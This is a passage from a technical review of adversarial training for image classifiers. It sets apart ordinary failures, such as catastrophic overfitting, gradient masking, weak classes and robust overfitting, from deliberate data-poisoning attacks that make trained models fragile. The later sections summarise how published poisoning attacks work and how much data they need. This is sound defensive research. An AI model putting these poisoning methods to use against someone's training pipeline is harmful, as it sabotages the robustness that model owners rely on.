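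The argument about averaging also rests on contradictory assumptions. Pan assumes that the drift is stationary, meaning that its typical size stays constant, but also that it grows with the number of steps. If the weights keep drifting further, their average eventually follows. On CIFAR-100, the average followed between 1 and 29 epochs later in all nine collapsed runs that Pan could reconstruct.

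The path may be less flat than the 7.5% suggests. The training protocol uses smoothed labels, with a target of about 60% for the correct class instead of 100%, so the loss cannot fall below roughly 1.4. If Pan measured the smoothed loss and it was 1.9, for example, a 7.5% change would be more than a quarter of the roughly 0.5 that training could still remove. The contrast with the drop in robustness would be smaller, but it would remain.

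The damage is also hard to locate in the weights. Pan restored the healthy values of the most-changed fifth of the network's weight arrays, but PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's failure to find a single filter responsible for the collapse in deep networks. Pan's result does not necessarily contradict the finding about a few channels, because each channel depends on weights in many earlier layers. Diagnosing a collapse will probably not reveal a single damaged component, and failing to find one is little evidence for or against sabotage.

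### Warning signs

The clearest early sign is a fall in the cosine between the direction of the training attack and that of PGD. In three seeds it fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. This warning lasts less than one epoch, so a check at the end of each epoch will usually miss it. Statistics based on fluctuations in the epoch-by-epoch curves gave a warning in only three of the eleven published runs. A widening gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is no better, since healthy runs show gaps of 15 points.

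Three seeds of one method are weak evidence for an alarm threshold. Taking the measurements can also change which runs collapse. When Pan added checks between batches, different seeds collapsed because the checks changed the sequence of random numbers. A team that repeats a failed run with extra logging may therefore get a healthy run without having fixed the cause of the failure.

After the collapse, a weak attack can make the model look robust when it isn't. Accuracy against PGD-3, with three steps of size 2, rose to 86% while PGD-10 broke the model. This is gradient masking, and a multi-step attack with too few steps can hide the failure as effectively as FGSM does. Wong and colleagues recommend a quick check with PGD-5 on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch, and stopping training when accuracy suddenly drops. In their plain FGSM run, this preserved 38.86% accuracy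 against PGD, though accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.14%. Given the PGD-3 result, ten or more steps would be safer for this check.

Even validation with PGD-10 failed to reveal one collapse. In a run with a stronger single-step method that Pan designed, validation accuracy against PGD-10 was still 59.2% at the end and the cosine was a healthy 0.854. On the test set, the network scored 25.6% against PGD-50 and 7.57% against AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution. However, the two evaluations used different attacks as well as different images, so ten steps may have been too few to expose the collapse. Running AutoAttack on the validation images would help to settle the question. Accuracy on unaltered test images, which takes much less computation to measure, also hinted at the collapse. The collapsed network scored 92.6% on these images,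 while healthy runs of the same method scored about 80%. An unexplained jump in accuracy on unaltered images during adversarial training is a good reason to run a stronger attack.

### Which inputs fail first

The images do not all fail together, even though the fall in average accuracy looks like a single event. Pan tested the 1,000 validation images at every checkpoint, with the same random start for each image every time, and counted an image as lost once it had failed at three checkpoints in a row. Of the images that were robust at first, 16% (about 70) were lost at least 100 batches before the median image. A checkpoint saved at that point would show lost robustness in only one group of inputs, much as it would after a targeted attack.

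The early failures were mostly images that the healthy network had classified by a narrow margin. At the first checkpoint, the correct class's raw score exceeded the highest wrong-class score by a median of 1.02 for the early failures and 1.62 for the rest. An independently trained network failed on the same images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The margins in one network also helped predict the order of failures in the other.

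**Failures that recur on the same inputs do not prove that someone has targeted those inputs.** Some images are closer to failure than others in any network trained on this data, so they can be expected to fail again. Suppose 60 images lose their robustness in one run and 40 of them lose it again under a new seed. That overlap would be very suspicious if every image were equally likely to fail, but it can occur without an attack because some images are more vulnerable.

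Two other findings support this. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports training networks on subsets of the CIFAR-10 training images grouped by gradient size. As the attack's step size grew, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first. Pan also ranked images by how they fared against AutoAttack in each of 16 healthy models, and the rankings agreed closely, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.82. Much of this agreement reflects ordinary difficulty, because a ranking based on unaltered images alone reached 0.79.

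A correlation of 0.48 is only moderate, and much of the order differed between the two runs. The second network's checkpoints were four times further apart, which blurs the order and may have lowered the correlation. Pan's results suggest that checking whether the failing images had small margins in a healthy checkpoint would be more useful than checking only whether the failures recur. A group that fails early despite large margins would be harder to explain by this kind of collapse. Nobody appears to have tested this check as a way of detecting an attack, and an attacker could choose images with small margins.

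### How common the collapse is now

Six years of remedies have not eliminated the problem. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared 19 fast methods with two multi-step PGD methods under identical conditions. They trained networks with each of the 21 methods using three seeds on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. For the two CIFAR datasets, they trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs. The benchmark does not include a count of collapses, but Pan later found eleven in its published CIFAR-10 curves. If the curves cover all 63 CIFAR-10 runs, about one run in six collapsed.

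The number of collapses counted depends on how collapse is defined. Pan required PGD-10 accuracy to fall by more than 30 points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three, with FGSM accuracy above 30%. This definition suits CIFAR-10, where healthy runs score around 50%. On CIFAR-100, the best method in the benchmark scored only 32.64% against PGD-10, so almost no run could fall by 30 points. It is therefore hard to calculate a collapse rate from the nine collapses Pan reports for CIFAR-100.

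The benchmark's result tables can also hide a collapse, because Pan and Yao score the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with the standard deviation across the three seeds:

| Training method | PGD-10 accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ELLE, which penalises curved loss | 50.74 ± 3.46 | 32.46 ± 25.27 |
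| FGSM with a random start | 49.15 ± 5.09 | 43.09 ± 5.33 |
| Plain FGSM | 42.99 ± 0.33 | 37.28 ± 0.30 |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 55.05 ± 0.34 | 50.49 ± 0.15 |

The AutoAttack result for ELLE is consistent with two seeds at about 47% and one at about 3%. PGD-10 accuracy varied far less, so the selection rule probably chose a checkpoint with masked gradients in the third seed. Plain FGSM has one of the smallest spreads, although it collapsed in all three of Pan's seeds under the same protocol. Its result looks stable because selecting the best checkpoint discards everything after the collapse. An evaluator needs the full training curve as well as the final score to tell whether a run collapsed.

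A remedy may fail on another seed or dataset. Mehouachi and Jabari used the benchmark's code to train with FGSM and two common stabilisers, a noisy start and a penalty on inconsistent outputs. Two seeds reached 49.34% AutoAttack accuracy, but in the third, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. Their own method was stable on CIFAR-10 but collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 with the same setting. A random start may only delay the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

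Results on ImageNet conflict on whether a random start makes FGSM training safer. At ε = 6, Mehouachi and Jabari list a PGD accuracy of 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.49% with a random start, both taken from de Jorge and colleagues. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the reverse, as their random-start run collapsed after three epochs and their plain FGSM run did not. The first comparison started from pre-trained networks, while the second used a different training schedule and didn't repeat runs with different seeds. A team therefore can't rule out catastrophic overfitting just because its training method is supposed to prevent it.

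The number of attack steps in training is a better guide. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw collapses with two-step PGD and with a method that reuses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update, though only at larger budgets than with plain FGSM. Training with PGD-10 remained stable up to ε = 16 on CIFAR-10. If a run trained with PGD-10 at an ordinary budget suddenly loses its robustness, catastrophic overfitting probably isn't the cause.

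## Ordinary causes that recur or depend on the seed

Training with a multi-step attack prevents most catastrophic overfitting, but other ordinary failures remain. Gradient masking in the TRADES variant can ruin a run with one seed but not another. Weak classes, conflicts between attacks, and robust overfitting tend to recur in every run, so a team might mistake them for the work of a persistent adversary.

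### TRADES runs with inflated PGD scores

TRADES trains on the unaltered image and adds a penalty for changing the output under attack. *SORA* gives an objective equivalent to

> min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ]

f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original. The correct label y appears only in the first term, so the penalty applies whether or not the original prediction was right. The weight β balances the two terms, and the developers of TRADES recommend 6 for CIFAR-10. During training, PGD-10 searches for the δ that maximises the divergence.

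Since the network trains against ten-step attacks, PGD-10 might seem a safe choice for validation. In October 2024, Li and colleagues showed how badly it can mislead, with two CIFAR-100 runs that differ only in their seed:

| Run | PGD-10 accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.4 | 20.3 | 4.1 |
| Unstable | 28.7 | 10.4 | 18.3 |

Anyone choosing between these runs by PGD-10 accuracy would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust against AutoAttack. The choice of test images can't explain the difference, because a gap of 9.9 points on 10,000 images is about twenty standard errors. The collapse in Pan's plain FGSM runs was visible as a fall in PGD-10 accuracy, but here PGD-10 accuracy rose.

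Li and colleagues found such runs more often with small batches, large learning rates and small values of β, and on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because small batches and large learning rates make the weight updates noisier. Someone who halves the batch size to fit a smaller graphics card could therefore start to see failures in some seeds. The failure rate in one laboratory's set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another's, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of research on robustness testing, lists gradient masking as a problem that is "still evolving", with no single procedure that covers every kind of model.

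### Checking whether the attack has converged

To trace the inflated scores to gradient masking, Li and colleagues used a measure called FOSC, the first-order stationary condition. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) introduced it to judge how well an attack has solved the inner maximisation. If x′ is the point where the attack stopped and g is the gradient of the loss there, then

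> FOSC = max over z within the budget of (z − x′) · g

This is the extra loss that the attack could still gain if the loss were a straight line around x′. For a budget of ε per pixel, the maximum has a simple form:

> FOSC = ε × (sum of the sizes of g's values) − (x′ − x) · g

For example, an image might have two pixels, with a budget of 1 and a gradient of (3, −1). If the attack has pushed both pixels up by 1, FOSC is 4 − 2 = 2. The first pixel is where it should be, but the second should have gone down, and moving it from +1 to −1 would add 2 to the loss. After that move, FOSC is zero and no small step within the budget raises the loss.

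A high FOSC after ten steps means that the attack has not converged, so the robust accuracy it produced is suspect. A low FOSC is less informative, because FOSC also goes to zero when the gradient vanishes and the attack is stuck. The CIFAR-10 network that withstood APGD-CE but not APGD-DLR could have passed this check for that reason. FOSC scales with the gradient, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

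Some unstable runs recover by themselves. Li and colleagues saw the inflated scores disappear later in training, which led them to suggest adding noise to the inputs when FOSC passes a threshold. If a team replaces a suspect folder of images shortly before a run recovers by itself, the replacement will appear to have fixed the problem. The final checkpoint may also look healthy after a long unstable period, and only AutoAttack scores for the intermediate checkpoints would show the gap opening and closing.

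### Classes that are weak in every run

A weak class is the easiest harmless cause to predict, because it is usually the same class each time. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.9% robust accuracy for ships and 21.2% for cats under PGD-20, for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The imbalance can be more extreme when there are more classes. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) reports a CIFAR-100 class with 0% robust accuracy, where the average was 28%. A cell at zero therefore does not prove tampering. TRADES also leaves some classes weak, and *WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023) reports 23% for its weakest CIFAR-10 class, against an average of 46%.

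The best evidence that these gaps are systematic comes from *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, which compares four training methods under five attacks on CIFAR-10. "Automobile" was the most robust class and "cat" the least robust in all twenty combinations. In the certified scores that Shah and colleagues computed, however, "automobile" ranked first in only 10 of 17 models. The order of the classes is thus a strong tendency, and a change of rank among the more robust classes doesn't mean much.

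Similarity between classes explains much of the weakness. Zhi and colleagues found that attacks mostly caused cats to be misclassified as other animals and seldom as vehicles. *Analysis and Applications* tested this by removing a class and retraining. Of 200 cat images that had been misclassified as dogs under attack, 119 became robust after retraining without dogs. Reducing β from 6 to 0.5 for dogs alone also raised robust accuracy on cats, from 26.2% to 33.6%, but lowered it on dogs from 43.0% to 34.1%. So when one class loses robustness, the cause may lie in the training images or settings of a similar class, and an investigator who inspects only the affected class could miss it.

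Backgrounds also affect robustness. In the same study, giving all 1,000 cat test images a white background raised their robust accuracy from 26.2% to 40.3%, while accuracy without an attack rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. A new supplier who photographs a product against a busier background could have the opposite effect without changing any labels.

Weak classes also lose the most robust accuracy when the attack gets stronger. For a network with standard adversarial training, switching from FGSM to PGD lowered robust accuracy by 16.2 points on cats and 9.6 on automobiles. Another experiment used a network that spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes, which makes it hard for PGD to find a useful direction. Multiplying the raw class scores by 50 before computing the attack's loss helped PGD find one. Average robust accuracy fell from 60.7% to 50.4%, but on cats it fell from 34.5%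 to 17.6% and on deer from 47.9% to 23.0%. A team that switches to a stronger attack may therefore see a class lose half its robust accuracy even though the model has not changed.

### Training methods that change the weak class

Several methods reduce these gaps by giving weak classes more influence during training. Pethick and colleagues sample more training images from the classes with the highest loss, but keep half of the probability evenly spread so that no class drops out of training. On CIFAR-10, their method raised the worst class from 23.5% to 32.0%, while the average fell from 51.4% to 50.1%. Zhi and colleagues calculate the class weights that make the overall loss largest, within a set distance of the starting weights, and train the network to reduce that loss. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) instead adds a penalty based on the confusion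 matrix, which shows which classes the network mistakes for which.

A class weight can have a large local effect and almost no effect on the average. With TRADES, Li and Liu raised the weight of the weakest class from 5% to 15% of the total. Robust accuracy on the worst class rose by 23.1%, and the average fell by only 0.09%. At a weight of 25%, both were lower than at 15%. Conversely, setting the weight too low by mistake would create a failure pocket that barely changes the average.

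A reference level for a class is therefore valid only for runs with the same training method and class weights. The runs should also have the same training budget, since *Enhancing Robust Fairness* cites a 2022 finding that a larger budget makes the classes more unequal. The average score can't be used to check the comparison, because Shah and colleagues found that models with higher overall scores tended to have larger gaps between classes.

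### When training against one attack weakens another

Many teams train against several attacks, and improving robustness to one can reduce robustness to another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers 21 attacks. Three limit the size of the change: ℓ∞ attacks limit the change to each pixel, ℓ2 attacks limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, and ℓ1 attacks limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The other 18 include blur, fog, snow, JPEG compression and elastic distortion.

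Wang and colleagues measured the conflicts using a CIFAR-10 network that was already robust to ℓ∞ attacks. They trained it against one attack after another, for three epochs each, and recorded how its robust accuracy changed against the rest. Training against ℓ∞ raised ℓ2 accuracy by 7.7 points, but training against ℓ2 lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 10.5 points. Training against JPEG compression did the most harm overall. Training against the "pixel" attack reduced robustness to that same attack, which the team attributes to instability early in fine-tuning.

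The changes in the table of results sum to −0.355, and Wang and colleagues take the negative total as evidence of interference. But the table covers eleven attacks and has 121 entries, so the mean change is a loss of only 0.3 points. The small mean is more useful for diagnosis, because individual scores moved by ten points or more while the average over attacks barely changed.

A short calculation shows how the conflict can arise. Suppose one training step moves the weights a small distance η against the gradient of the loss under attack q. The loss under another attack p then changes by roughly

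> − η × (gradient of p's loss) · (gradient of q's loss)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, both losses fall. When they are more than 90 degrees apart, a step that helps against q hurts against p. This expression is symmetric in p and q, so it cannot explain why ℓ∞ training helped against ℓ2 while ℓ2 training hurt against ℓ∞. The curvature of the loss could explain the difference, and so could the order of training, since the network had different weights when each effect was measured. Running the attacks in a different order would help separate these explanations.

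Wang and colleagues bring in curvature through a bound on the average loss over two attacks:

> change in average loss ≲ − s · d · cos ψ + ½ · λ · d²

Under the bound's assumptions, the average loss is sure to fall only while d is less than 2s · cos ψ / λ, where d is the distance that the weights move, s is the steepness of the average loss, ψ is the angle between the gradient of the average loss and that of the attack being trained against, and λ is the largest curvature. Training too long against one attack can therefore undo earlier gains even when the gradients broadly agree. Several methods pick an attack at random for each batch, so depending on the seed, a run of identical picks can push the weights too far in one direction.

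Average robust accuracy seems to vary little between seeds. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, its standard deviation was 0.40 points when the attacks came in random order and 0.15 when the order was fixed. Wang and colleagues do not report the spread for each attack, which could be larger.

The relative weights of the attacks have a more predictable effect. Wang and colleagues raised the weight of each ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attack from 1 to 12 and left the other 18 attacks at 1. Average accuracy against the three rose from 50.4% to 53.2%, while average accuracy against the others fell from 53.0% to 49.2%. The overall score stayed between 51.8% and 52.6%, partly because it used the same changing weights. Adding more attacks improved the overall average but slowly reduced robustness to the original three.

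Training against some combinations of attacks also protects against others. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes earlier work by Croce and Hein in which training against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks was enough to protect against ℓ2 attacks. But *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. When only the worst attack was counted, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average performance had improved. Low accuracy against an attack left out of training is therefore common, and an investigator should first check whether the mix of training attacks has changed.

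### The slow decline after the peak

Robust overfitting is a gradual loss of robustness on test images while robustness on training images keeps improving. It usually starts just after the first learning-rate decay, when the training schedule makes the weight updates smaller. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the typical pattern in a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-10 on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy against PGD-20 jumped when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, then fell over the following epochs.

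The decline is common in long runs at the usual budget of ε = 8. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* compares budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and finds that the decline is worse at the larger ones. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports it in a related method that trains against shifts in the whole data distribution. A new seed will not normally remove the decline, because the schedule and the limited training data stay the same.

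The loss falls on particular images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts the test images that were robust at the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy but not at the last checkpoint. They made up 10.21% of the test set with standard PGD training and 7.32% with TRADES. These figures don't subtract images that became robust in the meantime, so the fall in average robust accuracy may be smaller. The network still classified the images that lost robustness correctly when they were not attacked. The study's explanation is that the network has learned the features that matter but has also memorised noise in the training images, which bends the class boundary in ways an attack can exploit.

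Hard examples in both the training and test sets probably contribute to this process. A training image that doesn't fit the general pattern of its class can be fitted only by memorising it, more or less, and a test image close to a boundary needs only a small distortion to lose its robustness. If such images are concentrated in one class, a general decline will look local. Suppose 10% of all test images lose their robustness, but 25% of the cat images do. Comparing the best and last checkpoints would then show a large loss of robustness among cats, although the same process affected every class. These class figures are hypothetical, and the study's counts do not establish how the lost images are distributed.

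Robust accuracy on the training images helps identify robust overfitting. If it keeps rising while test accuracy falls, the network is probably memorising, whereas a fault that damages the network's robustness overall should lower both. This check is less useful for ruling out corrupted training data, because a network can fit corrupted images well and still fail on clean ones.

Timing is also useful when the runs being compared have the same optimiser and schedule. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), Muon, a newer optimiser, reached the robustness of ordinary gradient descent in about a third of the training time but did not prevent the late decline. Epoch 60 of a Muon run may therefore correspond to a much later epoch of a run using ordinary gradient descent. For training against several attacks, the same paper recommends choosing the checkpoint by the share of validation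 images that the model classifies correctly under every attack, because a checkpoint chosen for its accuracy against one attack may already be past its peak against another.

Some methods avoid the decline. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that BETA-AT, which changes how training searches for the worst alteration, produced a last checkpoint about as robust as its best one. A late fall in robustness would therefore be more surprising in a BETA-AT run than in a standard PGD run.

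### How the four causes differ

The table gives the usual pattern for each cause. A single run can combine several causes, for example when robust overfitting further reduces robustness in a class that was already weak.

| Cause | Where the loss appears | When it appears | How common it is | What a new seed does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking in TRADES | Low AutoAttack accuracy with normal or high PGD-10 accuracy, often with high FOSC | During training; it may end without intervention | Some seeds; more with small batches, large learning rates and small β | May remove it |
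| Persistently weak class | The same class under every attack, most of all under strong ones | At most stages of training | Found in nearly all published comparisons by class | Leaves the same class weak |
| Conflict between attacks | Attacks that training leaves out or gives less weight | After a change in the mix or order of training attacks | Common, but some attacks help each other | Usually leaves it in place; random choice of attacks adds variation |
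| Robust overfitting | Test images under attack, while robust accuracy on training images rises | Gradually, after the first learning-rate decay | Common in long runs, worse at large ε | Usually brings it back at about the same stage |

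## What deliberate interference does to robustness

Most published attacks on adversarial training make slight changes to the training images. The attacker leaves the labels correct and has no further contact with the run, so the dataset looks ordinary to anyone browsing it. Many of the experiments let the attacker alter the entire dataset, partly because some researchers study these attacks as a way to stop companies from training on people's photographs without permission.

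### Why the usual training budget can fail

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "stability attack" for a small change to the training data that makes adversarial training produce a fragile model. The paper explains the effect with a simple statistical model that has two classes, labelled −1 and +1. Each input has one strong feature, whose average equals the label, and many weak features, whose averages are η times the label, with η much smaller than 1. All the features have the same amount of random noise. A single weak feature gives almost no information about the class, but several hundred together give a lot.

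If η = 0.1 and an evader can shift every feature by up to ε = 0.2 at test time, the strong feature stays useful, since its average for class +1 drops only from 1 to 0.8. The average of each weak feature drops from 0.1 to −0.1, so the weak features now point to the wrong class. With 300 weak features and little enough noise, a classifier that uses all the features scores below 1% under this attack, while one that uses only the strong feature scores above 99%.

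On clean data, adversarial training finds the classifier that uses only the strong feature, because the simulated attack can subtract 0.2 from weak features that average 0.1. If a saboteur has already shifted every training feature by 0.2 towards the correct label, the weak features average 0.3. The simulated attack then reduces them to 0.1, so they are as useful as in ordinary training. Tao and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier in this case is the fragile one. A training budget of ε + η, or 0.3 in this example, cancels the weak features again, but with any smaller budget the model still relies on them.

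For real data, where η is unknown, Tao and colleagues prove that a training budget of 2ε is always enough. A poisoned image and an evader's input each lie within ε of the original image, so they are at most 2ε apart, and training at 2ε covers every input the evader could make. But this protects the model only if it can reach a low loss at the doubled budget, which is hard with real images.

In this model, the harmful change shifts the features towards the correct class, which makes the images easier to classify. A search for training images with unusually high loss would therefore probably miss the altered ones. Shifting the features towards the wrong class does no lasting harm, because adversarial training can still neutralise the weak features.

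### When accuracy rises and robustness falls

Tao and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 by changing every training image by up to 8 on the usual pixel scale. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the images with PGD:

| Training images | Training budget | Unaltered test images (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 82.17 | 56.63 | 50.63 | 46.99 |
| Poisoned | 8 | 88.07 | 47.93 | 37.61 | 35.44 |
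| Poisoned | 14 | 80.00 | 56.86 | 52.92 | 48.63 |

At the usual budget, accuracy on unaltered images rose by almost six points, so a team that watched only this score would see an improvement. But AutoAttack accuracy fell by 11.6 points, and FGSM accuracy fell too, unlike in catastrophic overfitting. The pattern was the same on three other datasets, where AutoAttack accuracy fell by 6 to 15 points. Five other architectures lost 12 to 14 points of accuracy against PGD-20, although the attacker had prepared the images with a ResNet-18.

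Raising the training budget to 14 restored the lost robustness. Tao and colleagues list no clean run at that budget, so the larger budget alone could explain the recovery. This is unlikely, because *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) reports that raising the budget from 8 to 16 on clean CIFAR-10 images changed a network's PGD-20 accuracy only from 51.71% to 52.54%.

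The same experiments suggest that the pattern can have a harmless cause. With clean images and a training budget of 4, the network scored 90.17% on unaltered images and 41.05% against PGD-20. The first score is five points higher than in the run with a budget of 8, and the second is nearly eleven points lower, much like the effect of the stability attack. A team that sees accuracy rise and robustness fall should check the budget in the configuration file before suspecting the images.

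### High training scores on poisoned images

Wang and colleagues' own attack, ADVIN, does far more damage. It changes pixels by up to 32, four times the usual limit in adversarial training, and adds features typical of another class to the images of each class. The network then learns to recognise each class partly by features that its clean test images lack. PGD-20 accuracy fell from 51.71% to 0.57%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.14% to 56.52%. Replacing standard adversarial training with TRADES raised PGD-20 accuracy only to 1.66%.

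While the test scores collapsed, robust accuracy on the training images rose above 95%, compared with about 70% in a clean run. Robust overfitting also opens a gap between training and test scores, but gradually and without such a large loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The errors also became concentrated. The network assigned 53% of one class's attacked test images to a single wrong class, up from 12%. When the attacker paired the classes differently, 54% still went to that same wrong class, so the errors do not reliably reveal the pairing.

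All these test scores come from images that the attacker has not altered. If a team splits its validation set off from a poisoned folder, the validation images carry the same misleading features as the training images, so the model could look highly robust on them. This is an inference from the high training scores, but it is a good reason to keep a validation set from an independent source.

### How the training budget changes the symptoms

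The same poisoned images can cause a failure that is obvious at one training budget and easy to miss at another. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, tested an older attack called REM, which changes pixels by up to 8. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results for REM with those for ADVIN. Each change is relative to a clean run with the same training budget.

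| Attack on the training images | Training budget | Change on unaltered test images (points) | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVIN, changes up to 32 | 8 | −28.6 | −51.1 |
| ADVIN | 16 | −0.6 | −8.3 |
| ADVIN | 32 | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| REM, changes up to 8 | 4 | −37.4 | −35.3 |
| REM | 8 | +2.2 | −12.6 |
| REM | 12 | +1.8 | −3.1 |

The two attacks are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues tested the last checkpoint at a fixed budget of 8, while Zhang and colleagues took the best score during training and tested at the training budget. With both attacks, however, as the training budget grows, accuracy on unaltered images returns to normal before robust accuracy does. A team that raises its budget moderately as a precaution could therefore turn an obvious attack into one that shows up only under PGD.

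Zhang and colleagues also tested a visible sticker covering 3% of every training image. At a training budget of 8, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 17.8 points and robust accuracy by 12.1 points. They based these figures on the best scores reached during training, because training on the poisoned images ended in a late collapse that early stopping can avoid. Some features of the data can therefore cause a collapse even in training with ten-step PGD.

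### How much data the attacker must control

These attacks are much weaker when the attacker controls only some of the images. Tao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both mixed poisoned with clean CIFAR-10 images, and also trained on the clean part alone. The table gives PGD-20 accuracy in per cent:

| Share poisoned | Stability attack, all images | Clean part only | ADVIN, all images | Clean part only |
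|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.63 | 50.63 | 51.71 | 51.71 |
| 20% | 50.56 | 49.78 | 51.64 | 49.51 |
| 40% | 49.20 | 47.17 | 48.68 | 46.67 |
| 60% | 46.98 | 44.95 | 44.47 | 42.64 |
| 80% | 43.66 | 37.99 | 37.92 | 35.15 |
| 100% | 37.61 | – | 0.57 | – |

An attacker who controls a fifth of the images has almost no effect on average robustness. Even ADVIN, which destroys robustness when it covers the whole dataset, leaves robustness at 37.92% when a fifth of the images are clean. A supplier who provides one of several data sources is therefore unlikely to cause a large overall drop, at least through attacks of this kind.

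Deleting the poisoned images made the model less robust in every mixture, because it also removed useful training data. So a further drop in robustness after a team removes a suspect folder doesn't rule out poisoning. Replacing the folder's images with clean copies is a fairer test.

### Deferred poisoning

The attacks described so far target adversarial training. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, mainly attack ordinary training, aiming to make a model fragile while its validation accuracy stays normal. The poisoned images steer the network towards a loss that is low at each image but has high curvature around it, meaning that its slope changes quickly. A tiny alteration to an image can then raise the loss a lot, even though the network gets the original right.

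The poisoning attack was hard to notice on Tiny-ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 reached 72% accuracy whether its training images were clean or poisoned. However, the smallest change needed to fool the network, measured with DeepFool, shrank on average from 0.28% to 0.09% of the image's size. The attack was easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where validation accuracy fell from 89% to 75% for a VGG16 and from 81% to 76% for a ResNet-18. The claim that validation accuracy stays normal therefore holds only for some datasets.

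Poisoning fewer images made the attack harder to spot. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the VGG16 network lost only two points of accuracy, while the DeepFool distance fell from 1.19% to 0.73%. With 20% poisoned, the distance was 1.03%, and the corresponding measures for FGSM and PGD were slightly better than in the clean model. As with the stability attack, poisoning 20% of the data did little harm.

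A test with random noise can expose deferred poisoning without a gradient-based attack. Gaussian noise lowered the clean VGG16 network's accuracy from 89% to 80%, and the fully poisoned network's from 75% to 45%. A team could run this check at every checkpoint with very little compute. But the result would not identify the cause, since any training fault that makes the loss steeper could have the same effect.

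Adversarial training restored only part of the lost robustness. In the later conference version, He and colleagues report an average DeepFool distance of 1.24% for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.39% for one trained on poisoned images. Adversarial training on the poisoned images raised the distance to 0.79%, TRADES to 0.85%, and a new method that penalises curvature to 1.54%. The new method also had the lowest accuracy, at 71%. The comparison includes no network adversarially trained on clean images, so it doesn't measure how much robustness the poison removes when a team already uses adversarial training.

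### Attacks on a single image

The attacks described so far lower robustness across the whole test set. Zhang and colleagues also tested a targeted attack, which makes an adversarially trained model assign one chosen test image to a class the attacker picks. The average accuracy curves, with and without PGD, were almost identical for clean and poisoned training sets. This is expected, because one image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.1 points within its class. A table of accuracy by class and attack would not reveal the poisoning either.

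Zhang and colleagues poisoned 4% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from one class, which is 40% of that class. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the poisoned images differed from the originals by up to 16 while the training budget was only 2. The attack succeeded in 62.5% of trials with a ResNet-18, the architecture the attacker had used to prepare the images. With a VGG-11, it never changed the prediction for the unaltered target, but when PGD also altered the target, the prediction changed in 10% of trials.

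Adversarial training offered some protection. An older attack designed for ordinary training succeeded in 95% of trials against an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. It succeeded against an adversarially trained one only when PGD also altered the target. The attacker had to know that the defender would use adversarial training and prepare the images accordingly.

Longer training made the attack much more successful. With one poisoned set, the attack on the unaltered target succeeded in none of the eight runs trained for 40 epochs, five of the eight trained for 60, and all eight trained for 80. Robust overfitting occurred in the two longer schedules but not the shortest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting makes the poison more effective, which is plausible because a network that memorises its training images also memorises the poisoned ones. However, the evidence covers a single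 target, and longer training could have helped the attack in other ways.

### Which images are easy to target

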